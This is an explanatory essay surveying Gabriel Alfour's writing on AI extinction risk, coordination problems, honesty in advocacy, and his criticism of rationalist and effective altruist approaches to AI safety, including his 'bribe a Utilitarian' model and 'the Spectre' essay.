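# Gabriel Alfour's writing on coordination, trust and AI politics

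## Who is Gabriel Alfour, and what has he written?

Gabriel Alfour is a technology entrepreneur and essayist who works on the risks of artificial intelligence. He co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture and devised the Direct Institutional Plan, the campaign group ControlAI's strategy for briefing lawmakers on those risks. Beyond AI, he writes about why large groups fail to act on dangers they can see, honesty and civic rules, and how to treat political enemies. He also writes, with some impatience, about the communities that first worried about AI, which he thinks never told the public plainly about their concerns.

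Alfour believes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, could kill every human. He therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from developing it.

### From programming languages to AI risk

The notes to Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, outline Alfour's career. He has a background in theoretical computer science. Just after university, he developed a new programming language and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy. He was already interested in AI, mostly as something that would speed up technology in general. He grew more concerned about catastrophe after using GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. He studied the field and joined EleutherAI, an online community for open-source AI, where he met Connor Leahy. The two founded Conjecture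 in 2022.

Alfour's years in crypto influenced his writing. His 2025 essay *It will cost you nothing to “bribe” a Utilitarian*, about how AI companies hire worried researchers, takes its title and central idea from folklore about buying control of a cryptocurrency for almost nothing.

In July 2025 Clearer Thinking listed Alfour as an adviser to ControlAI, but his role has been larger than that title suggests. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says he originated the group's Direct Institutional Plan.

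Alfour told Clearer Thinking that he worried about the pace of technology before he worried about AI, whereas many people who fear extinction from AI began by asking what a machine smarter than its makers would do. He likes to draw a graph showing the radius of the biggest bomb a million dollars can buy, which grows over time until it covers the whole Earth. The bomb is a metaphor and could equally be an engineered virus. He worries that no existing institution looks strong enough to guarantee that nobody sets it off. If someone discovered tomorrow how to build a nuclear weapon for under a thousand dollars, he says, a society with good enough institutions would be delighted and start planning what to do with the climate, while ours would be terrified.

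Alfour says AI would worry him a great deal even if it never acted on its own, because it speeds up the arrival of every other dangerous technology. Autonomous systems add to that worry. Once AI does the research that produces better AI, he expects growth faster than exponential, in jumps too sudden for anyone to manage. When Greenberg asked him whether AI was going to ruin everything, he said the most likely answer was yes, though people could do a lot to avoid it.

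These two worries support slightly different conclusions. Cheap bombs are an argument for better institutions, and perhaps for slowing down several technologies at once, but not for preventing superintelligence in particular. That call depends on the second worry, about systems that act and improve without people. A reader could accept the graph and still doubt that AI research will run away, or the reverse.

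### The main pieces

Alfour publishes on his personal blog, cognition.cafe, on X as @Gabe_cc, and on the forum LessWrong, where most of the criticism of his essays appears. LessWrong's audio feed, which narrates posts that its editors select or that score 125 or more in readers' votes, has carried both his attack on the AI safety community and *The Eldritch in the 21st century*, by PranavG and Alfour (2025).

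The essays that matter most for his argument are these:

- *For Civilization and Against Niceness* (Alfour, November 2023): a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who in Alfour's view confuses breaking the norms of civilisation with being unpleasant.
- *The Compendium* (2024), with Connor Leahy, Andrea Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi: a long introduction, for readers without technical training, to the race towards superintelligence, the extinction risk and what might stop it.
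- *The Eldritch in the 21st century* (11 September 2025), with PranavG: on living among systems, such as markets and social media, that people built but neither understand nor control.
- *How people politically confront the modern Eldritch* (late 2025): the sequel, on political movements that either fight one of these systems or surrender to it.
- *It will cost you nothing to “bribe” a Utilitarian* (2025): a formal model, which he labels a joke article that captures something true.
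- *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025): on the moment after which nobody can stop superintelligence any more.
- *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (21 February 2026): on a habit of finding reasons not to tell people about extinction risk.

Alfour's piece on points of no return explains his hurry. People in AI safety often argue about "timelines", their forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. A point of no return can come earlier, since the chance to stop a technology may vanish before the technology exists. One reader objected that governments which lack political will today may find it tomorrow. Alfour conceded that he had written unclearly but kept his position. He meant a state in which governments have become so captive that they have no independent will to govern left, and he thinks the world has already moved some way towards it. In the past, he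 wrote, a single G20 country might have made a ban on superintelligence its own priority, or a Western country might have led a collective fight against the big technology firms. He now finds that combination of leadership and willingness to act alone almost inconceivable. Until some government acts, though, it is hard to tell from outside whether governments have lost the will to govern for good or only for now. Alfour asked the reader for scenarios he might have missed.

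In a post on the "AI overhang", Alfour argues that existing models can do far more than anyone gets out of them, and that better prompts, further training and better surrounding software will bring out the rest over the next few years. Asked for an example of a neglected use, he replied that failing to think of one now proves little, because people know much more about what to do with models than they did three years ago. He has also posted work on how middle powers, states below the rank of the United States and China, might prevent superintelligence. *How to think about enemies* uses Greenpeace as its example of an opponent one should fight within the rules and still be ready to bargain with.

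Alfour writes in an informal, combative style. He signs off with "cheers", tells readers which objections he considers cowardly, and says when he is on weak ground. In the sequel on the Eldritch, for example, he warns that he understands people who surrender less well than people who fight, and that his account of them will be worse for it. *On lies and liars*, a follow-up to an earlier essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, opens with the admission "I am a bad writer" and an offer to pay for ghostwriters.

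### Ideas the essays take for granted

Much of this writing assumes the reader already knows some game theory, some moral philosophy, and how the people and groups in AI safety relate to each other. It relies mainly on four ideas.

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Suppose everyone at a concert is seated and has a view worth 10. If you alone stand, your view improves, and you get 12 even after subtracting 3 for tired legs. If everyone else stands and you stay seated, you see nothing and get 0. If everyone stands, the view is the same as when everyone sat, but their legs are tired, so each person gets 7. Standing is better for you whatever the others do (12 against 10, 7 against 0), so everyone stands and gets 7 instead of 10, though nobody has been stupid or malicious. An agreement to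 sit doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each person can still gain 2 by breaking it, so the audience needs someone, such as an usher, to enforce it.

The problem becomes easier if complaints from the people behind you reduce the value of standing alone to 9. Then nobody wants to stand as long as the others sit, but the audience members need confidence in one another. An announcement that they all hear may be enough, because each then knows that the rest have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

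An AI company that stops alone falls behind its rivals while the danger remains. This resembles the first concert and suggests a need for binding rules. Alfour also puts great weight on candour. *On lies and liars* argues that if AI developers and safety researchers stated their real views in public, everyone would see that the race is a dangerous gamble, and it would be easier to agree to stop it. That remedy suits the second concert better, because in the first, honesty helps people see that they need an usher but somebody must still hire one.

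Alfour's readers and the people he criticises come largely from two overlapping communities. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for studying reasoning and its failures. Yudkowsky had already been writing about dangerous AI for years, and the forum took up the subject long before most universities or governments did. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. It began with philosophers and charity evaluators who compared things like the cost of saving a life through different medical programmes, and it later became a major funder of AI safety work. Some members of these communities have gone on to work at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Neither community has an agreed position on publicity, and Yudkowsky himself co-wrote a 2025 book for general readers whose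 title states the danger bluntly, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When Alfour writes about "the community", he means a tendency he sees across many organisations, so readers have to judge each time how many people his description fits.

His disagreement with these communities is partly about ethics. A utilitarian judges an act only by how much good or harm results from it, which in practice often means comparing what happens if you do it with what happens if you don't. Suppose a company will fill a harmful job whether or not you apply. By this reasoning, the harm of the job hardly counts against you, because somebody else would have done it anyway, and any small improvement you make on the inside counts in your favour. Deontology is the view that some acts, such as lying, are wrong in themselves, whatever their results.

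A utilitarian and a deontologist can answer the same question differently. A minister asks an adviser whether AI might kill everyone, and the adviser thinks it might. A utilitarian adviser may conclude that she wouldn't be invited back if she gave a frank yes, and that a softer answer now would give her more influence later. A deontologist adviser tells the minister what she thinks, because she believes misleading him is wrong even if it would work.

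Alfour favors following rules over calculating consequences case by case. *On lies and liars* recommends deontology as a baseline, with exceptions for lying to a murderer who comes to the door looking for your friend, bluffing in games, and fending off people who pry into your private life. The essay argues that feeling cleverer than a rule is much easier than doing better than it, so anyone who finds a good reason to exempt their own case has most likely made a mistake. Finding the mistake takes time and attention, and people should follow the rule first and examine their reasoning later, if they like. These are largely arguments from results, because they rest on the claim that people who calculate case by case will calculate badly, particularly when the answer suits them. A careful utilitarian could accept all of this and adopt the same rules, so the dispute is more about how far clever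 people can trust their own calculations than about what makes an act right.

The last of the four ideas is the Overton window, the range of policies that can be proposed in public without seeming extreme. It is named after Joseph Overton, an American think-tank executive who thought that politicians mostly choose from policies the public already accepts, and that think tanks should work on moving that range. An adviser who believes in the window will tell a campaigner to start near its edge, for example by asking for transparency this year and leaving bans for later. According to Alfour, policy experts gave ControlAI this kind of advice, warning that lawmakers were not ready to hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. He thinks the experts misread the obstacle. Most politicians, he says, had never heard of these ideas, so they had not judged them extreme.

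## Why does he think societies struggle to cooperate, and what would restore trust?

The people at the concert at least know why they are all standing. PranavG and Alfour think modern societies are usually worse off, because people don't understand the systems they live in well enough to say what has gone wrong or who could fix it. *The Eldritch in the 21st century* compares these systems to the creatures in cosmic horror fiction, which ordinary people can neither understand nor influence, but which can ruin their lives and even alter their thoughts. The essay calls such systems, including markets, governments, bureaucracies and social media, the Modern Eldritch.

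### How people came to feel powerless

For most of history, the forces that frightened people were natural. Science has since explained many of them. We can now detect many natural disasters early, we mostly know what people die of, and doctors diagnose mood disorders where our ancestors suspected demons. To do this, people built universities, global markets and large bureaucracies. According to the essay, nobody can steer these systems, but getting rid of them would be a disaster because everyone depends on them.

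Modern societies also discarded the religions and rituals that had helped people live in a hostile world. The authors don't ask for the old beliefs back, but they think people could have kept some of the rituals without them, or tried different norms in different places. Instead, they say, societies got rid of the sacred so thoroughly that people hardly have words for the problems it used to solve.

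The paradoxical result is that rich countries now struggle to keep housing affordable or to have enough children to replace themselves, even though people wrote new constitutions 250 years ago and later went to the Moon. The birth rate is a weaker example than it looks. The essay describes it as strange that people had more children when half of all children died before the age of ten, but demographers generally treat falling child mortality as one reason families became smaller. Housing is a better example, but homeowners gain from high prices, so part of that problem is a conflict of interest that would remain even if everyone understood it.

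One reader objected that such systems have always existed, and that people used to worry about them less because famine and disease were worse. Another replied that academia and social media algorithms are new, and that the governments of 10,000 years ago were simple enough to understand. The first reader had already conceded that an economy where 90% of people grow food is easier to manage than ours. That leaves a narrower claim than the essay's sweeping history, which is that these systems have grown complicated faster than our understanding of them has improved. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to measure the complexity or the understanding.

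### Experts as priests

The authors say most people don't expect they could understand how a phone, a vaccine or a market works, even if they studied it. This changes why they rely on experts. A programmer who trusts her doctor does so to save time, and believes she could read the medical research if she had to. Someone without that belief depends on the doctor as a medieval villager depended on a priest to interpret scripture.

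Older societies gave priests authority and often demanded poverty, celibacy or extra rituals in return. Alfour thinks modern societies are too attached to equality to admit that experts hold a similar position, so they never impose matching duties, and people come to resent the experts. The internet was supposed to make such authorities unnecessary, as the printing press was during the Reformation, but it brought many conspiracy theories. He admits that this is an explanation after the fact.

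It also understates how much we ask of experts. A doctor or lawyer can lose her licence for conduct that would bring a shopkeeper no penalty. The description fits policy analysts and AI researchers better, since they advise the public on serious matters but have no licence that could be revoked.

A reader objected that people of average intelligence can understand most complex subjects. The reader offered to explain everything from logic gates to why a phone responds to a touch in a manageable number of hours, and said that anyone can read a city's zoning rules and go to the meetings about them. Alfour replied that he had meant people's hopes, not their abilities, but added that the hopelessness is often justified. He thinks people are largely right about what they are bad at, and that most never sit the bar exam because they would fail it.

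Another reader argued that nobody, however talented, has time to master every field that affects their life, and that even a mediocre lawyer knows far more law than a well-read scientist. This is enough for the essay's purpose, because it means everyone has to take most things on trust, so it matters a great deal whether the experts they rely on tell them the truth.

### Stolen phones in London

The essay's most detailed example is theft in London. Thieves tried to snatch the narrator's phone twice in a year. Lawrence Newport, of the campaign group Looking for Growth, left a bicycle with a GPS tracker outside Scotland Yard, the headquarters of the Metropolitan Police, and somebody quickly stole it. The police didn't check the cameras or pursue the thief, and a sergeant explained that the force was short of money and prioritised domestic abuse. According to the essay, Londoners now put up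 with theft as people in Japan put up with earthquakes.

A fix would begin with the dull work of studying how the police get their funding, finding out why the courts have a backlog, and drafting laws with stronger sentences where needed. Campaigners would then have to make the diagnosis common knowledge, attract media attention and press politicians until they passed the laws. The authors say that nobody knows how to do all this reliably.

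The figures support the complaint about theft more than the comparison with earthquakes. The Office for National Statistics counted more than half a million shoplifting offences in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, the most since comparable records began. But the Metropolitan Police reported that phone thefts in London fell by more than a tenth in 2025, after years of steep increases and a series of operations against the gangs that ship stolen phones abroad. Thieves still took tens of thousands of phones, and the fall may have had other causes. Even so, it seems a government can reduce theft with ordinary effort.

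One reader made the same point about whole countries, arguing that Iceland, Switzerland, Norway and Singapore work quite well even though they have global markets and social media too. On this view, London faces local political obstacles that people need to overcome one by one, and talk of horrors beyond human understanding is a way of avoiding that work. The objection is a good one for theft and housing but weaker for AI, because Norway can't protect itself from other countries' superintelligence by being well run.

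### Does nobody have power?

The essay says that "no one has power". It argues that people invent villains, such as the deep state or the capitalists, because a villain would at least mean that somebody was in charge. Elon Musk bought Twitter, helped Donald Trump win an election and set up a government office to cut spending. He left within months, as Trump backed a bill that increased the deficit. In Britain, Dominic Cummings ran the campaign to leave the European Union and became Boris Johnson's senior adviser. He lost the job little more than a year later, and immigration rose to a record, although Brexit was supposed to reduce it.

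Both men failed to get what they had promised, but they did change things. Britain left the European Union, and Musk's office helped to dismantle the main American foreign aid agency. One reader made the general point that a president with a mandate to make everything much better would face endless compromises, while one with a mandate to make everything much worse would have an easy job. Another reader noted that a handful of companies control social media algorithms and could improve them if they wanted to.

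Alfour's politics involves briefing lawmakers, which would be pointless if they had no power, so the claim makes more sense if it means that nobody can steer an economy or a culture at will. A legislature can still forbid a particular activity, and stopping something is often easier than running it well. But a ban on superintelligence would need inspectors, penalties and agreements between rival states, and somebody would have to build those institutions and keep them working for decades.

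### Fighting and surrendering

In the sequel, *How people politically confront the modern Eldritch*, Alfour describes two bad responses to this powerlessness. The first, which he calls FIGHT, is to blame one system for everything and try to destroy it. He says people who do this forget why anyone built the system and don't see that other systems would replace it.

Reactionaries blame modernity and want to go back to tradition. Alfour replies that people in the past died younger, were poorer and had less freedom, and that many traditions met violent opposition when they were new. Communists blame capitalism. He takes their complaint about alienation seriously, since a factory worker who never sees the finished product and gets no share of the profit has little reason to care about the work. But he says communists have no standard plan for how a small region could try going without markets,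 and he thinks any system of government must allow that kind of trial. Anarchists, whether they prefer communes or free markets, blame the state, and he answers that failed states are terrible places to live.

SURRENDER means choosing one system and trusting it to take care of everything. Some environmentalists surrender to nature. Alfour cites a January 2019 letter in which Greenpeace and more than 600 other groups promised the US Congress that they would oppose climate legislation that promoted carbon trading, carbon capture or nuclear power. Other people surrender to technology and markets. They start from the reasonable idea that it is better to be richer, all else equal, then claim that wealth has been the main cause of freedom and social progress, so they see any limit on technology as an attack on progress. The last group surrenders to a strong leader. Trump is Alfour's main example,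 though he says much the same of people who gave their loyalty to Joe Biden or Kamala Harris while knowing less about them than about a friend's friend.

Alfour says he is describing the emotional appeal of these movements without discussing their ideas, but leaving out the ideas makes the movements easier to dismiss. He is also careless in places. He presents Moloch, the child-eating god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as the communists' name for capitalism, and counts Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch as part of that story. But Alexander was writing about a subject close to Alfour's own, and used the name for coordination problems in general, including arms races.

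Alfour objects to fighting because people depend on the systems they want to tear down. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence, so this objection doesn't apply to campaigning against it, even if a critic could call that campaign a case of FIGHT. The objection applies more to campaigns against existing AI, which more than a billion people use.

He promised to describe his own approach in a third part, which does not seem to have appeared, but the first essay gives some hints. It praises Looking for Growth for drafting a bill and talking to lawmakers, and d/acc, a programme from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, for technology that helps people coordinate. It also calls for a detailed understanding of how politics and collective action work, and compares the effort required to the Scientific Revolution.

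A reader of the sequel doubted that understanding would be enough, because they knew why potato chips were tempting and what to do about it, and still ate too many. Alfour called this a great example and replied that some people do stop overeating chips because they understand themselves better. That is true, but a group faces a difficulty that an individual doesn't, since everyone at the concert can understand the problem and still have a reason to stand.

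### Laws with expiry dates

In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Alfour says that institutions decay by default, as companies and families do, and that large ones decay faster. He would put an expiry date on every law and institution, and perhaps on every company, so that someone had to attend to renewing it. The alternative is a permanent "maintenance tax", the continual work of repairing old institutions, which he thinks Western countries neglect because it isn't glamorous.

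American states have tried something similar. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that closed certain agencies automatically unless legislators renewed them, and most other states soon followed. Several later gave up, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. An expiry date forces a review but doesn't guarantee a careful one, and it gives lobbyists a regular chance to kill a law that works.

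He also wants far more experiments. One city could try a new minimum wage before the whole country adopts it, and he would welcome one anarcho-capitalist city and one communist city. He regards any regulation as a first attempt that people should expect to replace. When Greenberg said that Americans might do better to follow their existing constitution more carefully, Alfour answered that progress rarely comes from throwing old things away. He doubted that people today could easily design a better constitution than the one written in the eighteenth century, which he blamed on a lack of ambition rather than intelligence.

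His clearest example of neglect is social media, where he said governments gave up on regulation after regulating newspapers, radio and television. He would give small group chats strong privacy and hold anyone with more than a million followers to stricter rules on false news and personal attacks. Judges, not a ministry, would decide the cases. He likes open competition between ideas but thinks it needs good rules, just as professional mixed martial arts is better to watch than a street fight. He credits Wikipedia's success mostly to its customs, such as the instruction to assume good faith, and only slightly to its software.

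### Civility without niceness

*For Civilization and Against Niceness* discusses such customs. In it, Alfour separates being civil, which means keeping to shared rules, from being nice, which means being pleasant. Society wants companies to obey the law and compete fiercely. It wants defence lawyers to respect the rules of the court and attack the prosecution's case as hard as possible, even for a guilty client, because this gives the judge more information. He thinks niceness damages research. Criticising a colleague's bad paper in public can hurt a career, so weak papers go unchallenged. Rules become easier to break whenever a group makes it risky to confront the people who break them.

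Several readers thought Alfour was attacking something Alexander had never defended. They took Alexander's "niceness" to include the way a lawyer can destroy the other side's argument without screaming at anyone. Much of the quarrel is about what that word means. A reader with experience of scientific peer review raised a more useful objection: polite criticism often gets better results, because authors who don't feel attacked are more willing to fix their mistakes. The reader added that this works when the review is private, the reviewer is anonymous and the reviewer can block publication. Someone who criticises an AI company from outside usually can't block anything, and public embarrassment may be the only pressure available.

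### Lying by leaving things out

Alfour thinks civility includes a duty to say what you believe when the matter is grave. He and Leahy applied that rule to AI in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), where he is named as "Gabe"; he later called it his own post. The essay is aimed at people who privately think all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but who consider a halt unrealistic and campaign in public only for something milder. They avoid false statements, but choose their words so that nobody learns what they want. Leahy and Alfour call this lying because it predictably leads others to believe false things.

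Their example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps building more powerful AI but promises to add safeguards or pause if its models become too dangerous. Some researchers praised these policies loudly without saying that they wanted a halt. According to the essay, politicians and journalists then concluded that hardly anyone in AI safety wanted one, and AI companies used this against those who said so openly. Each cautious person made it harder for the next to be honest, which is itself a coordination problem. The essay called for prominent organisations to go first by saying publicly that AI progress should stop and that there is otherwise more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Safety staff at the companies could then repeat it, followed by those company leaders who agreed.

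In the most popular reply to the essay, a reader objected to the word "lie". Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour, the reader wrote, can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That seems right, as long as the campaigner admits to preferring $20 when asked. The essay's complaint still applies to people who hide their preference, but not to everyone who supports a compromise, and the essay doesn't always distinguish the two groups.

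In *On lies and liars*, Alfour defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. One reader asked who has to be able to predict this, arguing that if listeners could, they would discount the lie, and if only an all-knowing observer could, the definition would be useless in practice. Another reader pointed to confidential information, which people may have no right to reveal even though it affects what they believe about many things.

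The essay also explains how honest people come to repeat falsehoods. Newcomers to a group raise many concerns, most of them mistaken but a few sound. Dealing with a sound concern would mean changing something, so members find a plausible answer instead. The best answers survive, and after some years the group has a convincing reply to almost any doubt. New members find these replies persuasive and pass them on in good faith. But a group that is right will also collect good answers to common objections, so Alfour's test is whether you can predict someone's conclusions from what suits their group. The test applies equally to his own allies.

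To restore trust, he advises people to take simple steps like moving important conversations into public, asking increasingly concrete questions and getting commitments in writing. He also warns against arguing with a dishonest opponent in private, because the opponent can then prepare an answer to your best point without damaging their reputation.

He was more forgiving when he spoke to Clearer Thinking about health authorities during the Covid pandemic. He thought it was bad that they had said untrue things, but he said that authorities sometimes lie and that people should judge them by how often they do it and how important the subject is. He values official statements partly because they give everyone something to agree on. But a pandemic is surely a grave matter, and he and Leahy had ruled out public lies about grave matters unless the reason was very strong. A cautious AI researcher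 could ask for the same leniency.

### Arguments that can justify anything

Clever people can usually find such a reason. Buterin addresses this problem in an essay that Alfour shared on LessWrong as "From Vitalik: Galaxy brain resistance". *[Linkpost] Galaxy brain resistance*, a short post, gives Buterin's definition. A style of argument is resistant if it is hard to misuse in defense of something you had already decided to do for other reasons. "I can do more good from the inside" has very little resistance, because almost anyone can say it about almost any employer. Buterin recommends holding firm principles that override clever reasoning and avoiding incentives that would distort that reasoning. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up the most advanced fully autonomous AI.

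Firm principles will sometimes block a good argument along with the bad ones, and Alfour accepts this. But the Modern Eldritch doesn't do well on Buterin's test either. If theft rises, someone using the idea can blame a system beyond anyone's control, and if theft falls, they can say that the system changed for reasons nobody understands. The idea would be useful to campaigners only if it helped them tell in advance which problems a government can solve with ordinary effort.

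## Why does he say rationalists and effective altruists failed on AI risk?

In his essay on bribing a utilitarian, Alfour also criticizes the excuse that Buterin warned about, "I can do more good from the inside". He wrote the essay as a mock research paper about how an AI company can hire people who fear its work while giving them very little in return. He thinks this has happened at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that similar reasoning kept much of the AI safety community from warning the public.

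### Buying worried researchers for almost nothing

The model consists of a company racing to build powerful AI and a pool of utilitarians who think the race is dangerous. If the company hires at least k of them, it gains U, because their presence impresses governments and the press. Alfour assumes that each researcher could find a comparable job elsewhere. By joining, they gain the safety premium, the extra pay or concession an AI company must offer to hire someone who thinks its work is dangerous.

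Normally, you'd expect a deal only if k researchers would join for premiums totalling less than U. Alfour says a utilitarian instead compares what the company will concede if she joins with what it will concede if she doesn't. So the company offers each of the first k researchers a tiny premium, ε, and they all accept because a small concession is better than none. The company gets something worth U for k × ε in total, and it can make ε as small as it wants.

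Suppose ten researchers each value the harm from a project at 1,000, and each believes that refusing a job there would cut the chance of that harm by 0.1%. By each one's estimate, accepting adds 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 in expected harm, so each takes the job for a premium just above 1, and the company pays about 10 in all. Whether that was enough depends on what they could have done together. If the effects of refusing just add together, ten refusals cut the chance of harm by 1%, which is worth 10, and the premiums were fair. But if the project couldn't win government approval without a safety team, and a joint refusal would have halved the chance of harm, they gave up something worth 500 for 10.

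The argument therefore works only if the group's effect is much larger than the sum of its members' individual effects, and if each member considers only her own effect. There must also be more than k willing researchers, because with exactly k, any of them could ruin the deal by refusing, and so could hold out for far more than ε. Finally, the researchers must be unable to make binding agreements with one another, since a union could demand a share of U.

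The cryptocurrency argument behind the essay's title comes from the economist Houy (2014). His paper *It will cost you nothing to "kill" a proof-of-stake crypto-currency* considers currencies in which owning more coins gives you more control over which transactions go through. An attacker who buys more than half the coins can destroy the currency. In Houy's model he can buy them for almost nothing, though most people assumed this would cost a fortune. He approaches holders one at a time with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone knows that destroying the currency is worth more to him than the coins he would hold. When he needs only one more coin, a holder who refuses will see her coin become worthless as soon as the attacker buys from someone else, so she may as well sell for almost nothing. The holder before her foresees this and also sells, and the same reasoning applies back to the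 first holder. If the attacker would rather keep the coins and earn interest on them, holders don't expect the currency to die, so they don't sell cheaply.

Both models have a threshold and sellers who can't act together. But Houy works out why the price collapses, whereas Alfour more or less assumes it when he says that utilitarians accept any premium above zero. Houy's sellers aren't utilitarians and only want money, which suggests that the weakness is a lack of coordination and that a selfish researcher would take the job too. A utilitarian who thought her refusal would encourage others to refuse might turn the job down.

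Users of Peercoin, one of the currencies Houy mentioned, disputed his argument in *(Debunked) It will cost nothing to kill a pos crypto currency*, a forum thread started by Percy520. One holder wrote that he wouldn't sell his coins for nothing even if an attack seemed likely to succeed, because the attacker may have to pay more and more to get enough of them.

A reader of Alfour's essay made a similar point about researchers, arguing that premiums should rise because several AI companies must bid against each other for them. Alfour replied that the model already allows for bargaining power, and that an influx of willing recruits lowers premiums however many companies there are. He cited 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career advice organisation that tried to increase the supply and is proud that people it advised now work at DeepMind and Anthropic. Both effects are ordinary supply and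 demand, but premiums would fall almost to zero only if recruits were so plentiful that companies didn't need to compete for them. Alfour gives no figures on what safety researchers have been able to demand.

Another reader asked whether safety researchers are supposed to do good through their work or through the concessions they extract. If the work itself does good, the world should want as many researchers as possible, even if they ask for little in return. But if the good comes from concessions, they should form a closed shop, a union that controls who can take the jobs. Alfour clearly doubts that the work does much good. He writes that people join to change things from the inside "without ever producing measurable safety improvements", but he gives no measurements to support this.

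In *What just happened?*, an essay about safety research at the leading companies, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 describes a colleague who was working that year on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. The colleague presented it as safety work, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers who cared about safety joined him. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. The writer expects that the ChatGPT team thought somebody else would release such a product if they didn't. But the most likely competitors also employed researchers who cared about safety and justified their work in the same way.

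People disagree about how much the safety work contributed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if its makers had trained it on good sample conversations instead. The essay's author replies that OpenAI found raters preferred a model trained with the technique to one more than 100 times larger that had learned from examples. This history supports Alfour's claim that people who feared AI helped speed it up. It is weaker evidence that they did so for a tiny premium, since many of them seem to have believed in the projects.

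The model also assumes that the recruits are utilitarians. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that people who influence AI development sincerely hold utilitarian beliefs, but warns that these beliefs could lead them to accept AIs replacing humans. Anyone who welcomed that outcome wouldn't need a premium.

Alfour extends the argument to people outside the companies, such as those who ask politicians to secure voluntary commitments, or who stay friendly with a company in the hope of rewarding good behaviour. As a remedy, he suggests that communities criticise members who take jobs at these companies, which makes joining less attractive and works like collective bargaining. This helps explain his harshness. He doesn't expect to change the minds of people who have already joined, but he wants those around them to see the decision as a lack of courage.

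### The Spectre

In his 2026 essay on the AI safety community, Alfour uses the name "the Spectre" for a pattern that keeps producing alternatives to telling people plainly about extinction risk. He describes how people who might have given that warning can instead work on AI risk in respectable ways that don't require telling a lawmaker that AI might kill everyone. An investor can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join an AI company's safety department or, if she worries about conflicts of interest, an evals organisation, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. A policy analyst can work for a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to the officials it advises, and a philanthropist can pay for any of this.

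Alfour blames this on fear and unease, a taste for overly clever plans, enthusiasm for the technology, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies. He says no person or group is behind it. Under these pressures, a project that sounds sophisticated and doesn't alienate friends at the companies finds money and staff, while a blunt one struggles. After ten years of this selection, most of the surviving projects avoid the subject, even if each is defensible and everybody involved acted in good faith. Alfour says he often met this pattern while raising money for ControlAI, when people asked why they shouldn't fund something less problematic.

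Effective altruism does have financial ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of the movement's grant-making, was an early investor in the company, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo writes that rationalists and effective altruists dislike thinking about how incentives and power skew their own judgement. He includes himself, and regrets accepting an offer from a research organisation without considering more carefully how joining might be bad.

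But people can avoid the subject for other reasons. One reader of the Spectre essay found the arguments for catastrophe quite solid, but wondered whether they were as absurd as many others think. The reader also feared that stopping AI would require controls on computers, and perhaps on private life, which governments already seemed too keen to impose. Such doubts may keep someone quiet even if they have no wish to please an AI company.

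The community has also given plain warnings. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The heads of leading AI companies and many prominent academics signed it. Alfour says he shares it more often than any other piece of evidence, but that it is getting old and the signatories have been less explicit since.

### Is it dishonest to work on something else?

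A critic on LessWrong accused Alfour of treating people who chose incremental work as morally corrupt. The critic argued that better evaluations, research on catching AIs that misbehave, or more money for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, might reduce the danger more than a campaign for a moratorium. Alfour would have to show that his own methods clearly do better before condemning people who choose such work, the critic wrote, and his evidence was underwhelming. The critic also pointed out that Ben Lake, an MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, gave a speech on superintelligence in which he talked at length about experiments by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Another reader agreed that campaigners need this kind of evidence, and thought a good physicist should probably study how AI models work while gifted speakers talk to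 politicians.

Alfour answered that the critic had misread him. He had meant that a group of organisations had worked to avoid talking about extinction risk, and he suspected that the critic knew this and thought the results justified it. He thinks people at an AI policy organisation who believe in the risk are dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear. He said that if the AI Security Institute's staff care mainly about extinction, it is bad that the institute's report on AI trends doesn't mention it.

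This complaint follows from his views on lying, and it would hold even if testing AI models were the best possible use of money. But it doesn't apply to an evaluator who tells everyone that AI may kill us all and then goes back to testing models. To criticize her, he has to claim that her work doesn't help, and he does claim this. He writes that when donors suggested less problematic projects, he always answered that they don't work. The critic was right to ask for evidence, because this is a claim about results.

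Another reader accused ControlAI itself of dishonesty. Before it focused on superintelligence, the group ran short campaigns, including one against deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people). The reader called that campaign misleading and guessed that Alfour had mostly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and asked which passages exaggerated the problem. In the essay, he says that ControlAI started with short campaigns to get funding, and that it talked about extinction risk at the time, among many other things. By his own standard, the deepfakes campaign was honest if the lawmakers and voters it reached could tell what ControlAI was most worried about.

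### Do tests of AI models create false confidence?

Alfour has a more technical objection to evals organisations. He argues in *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* that models have many untapped abilities, because companies rush to build the next model before they have explored the last. This undermines any policy of stopping when tests reveal a dangerous ability, because by then the model may be capable of much worse. He told one reader that the tests will make AI look safer than it is unless today's evaluators are better at drawing out abilities than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

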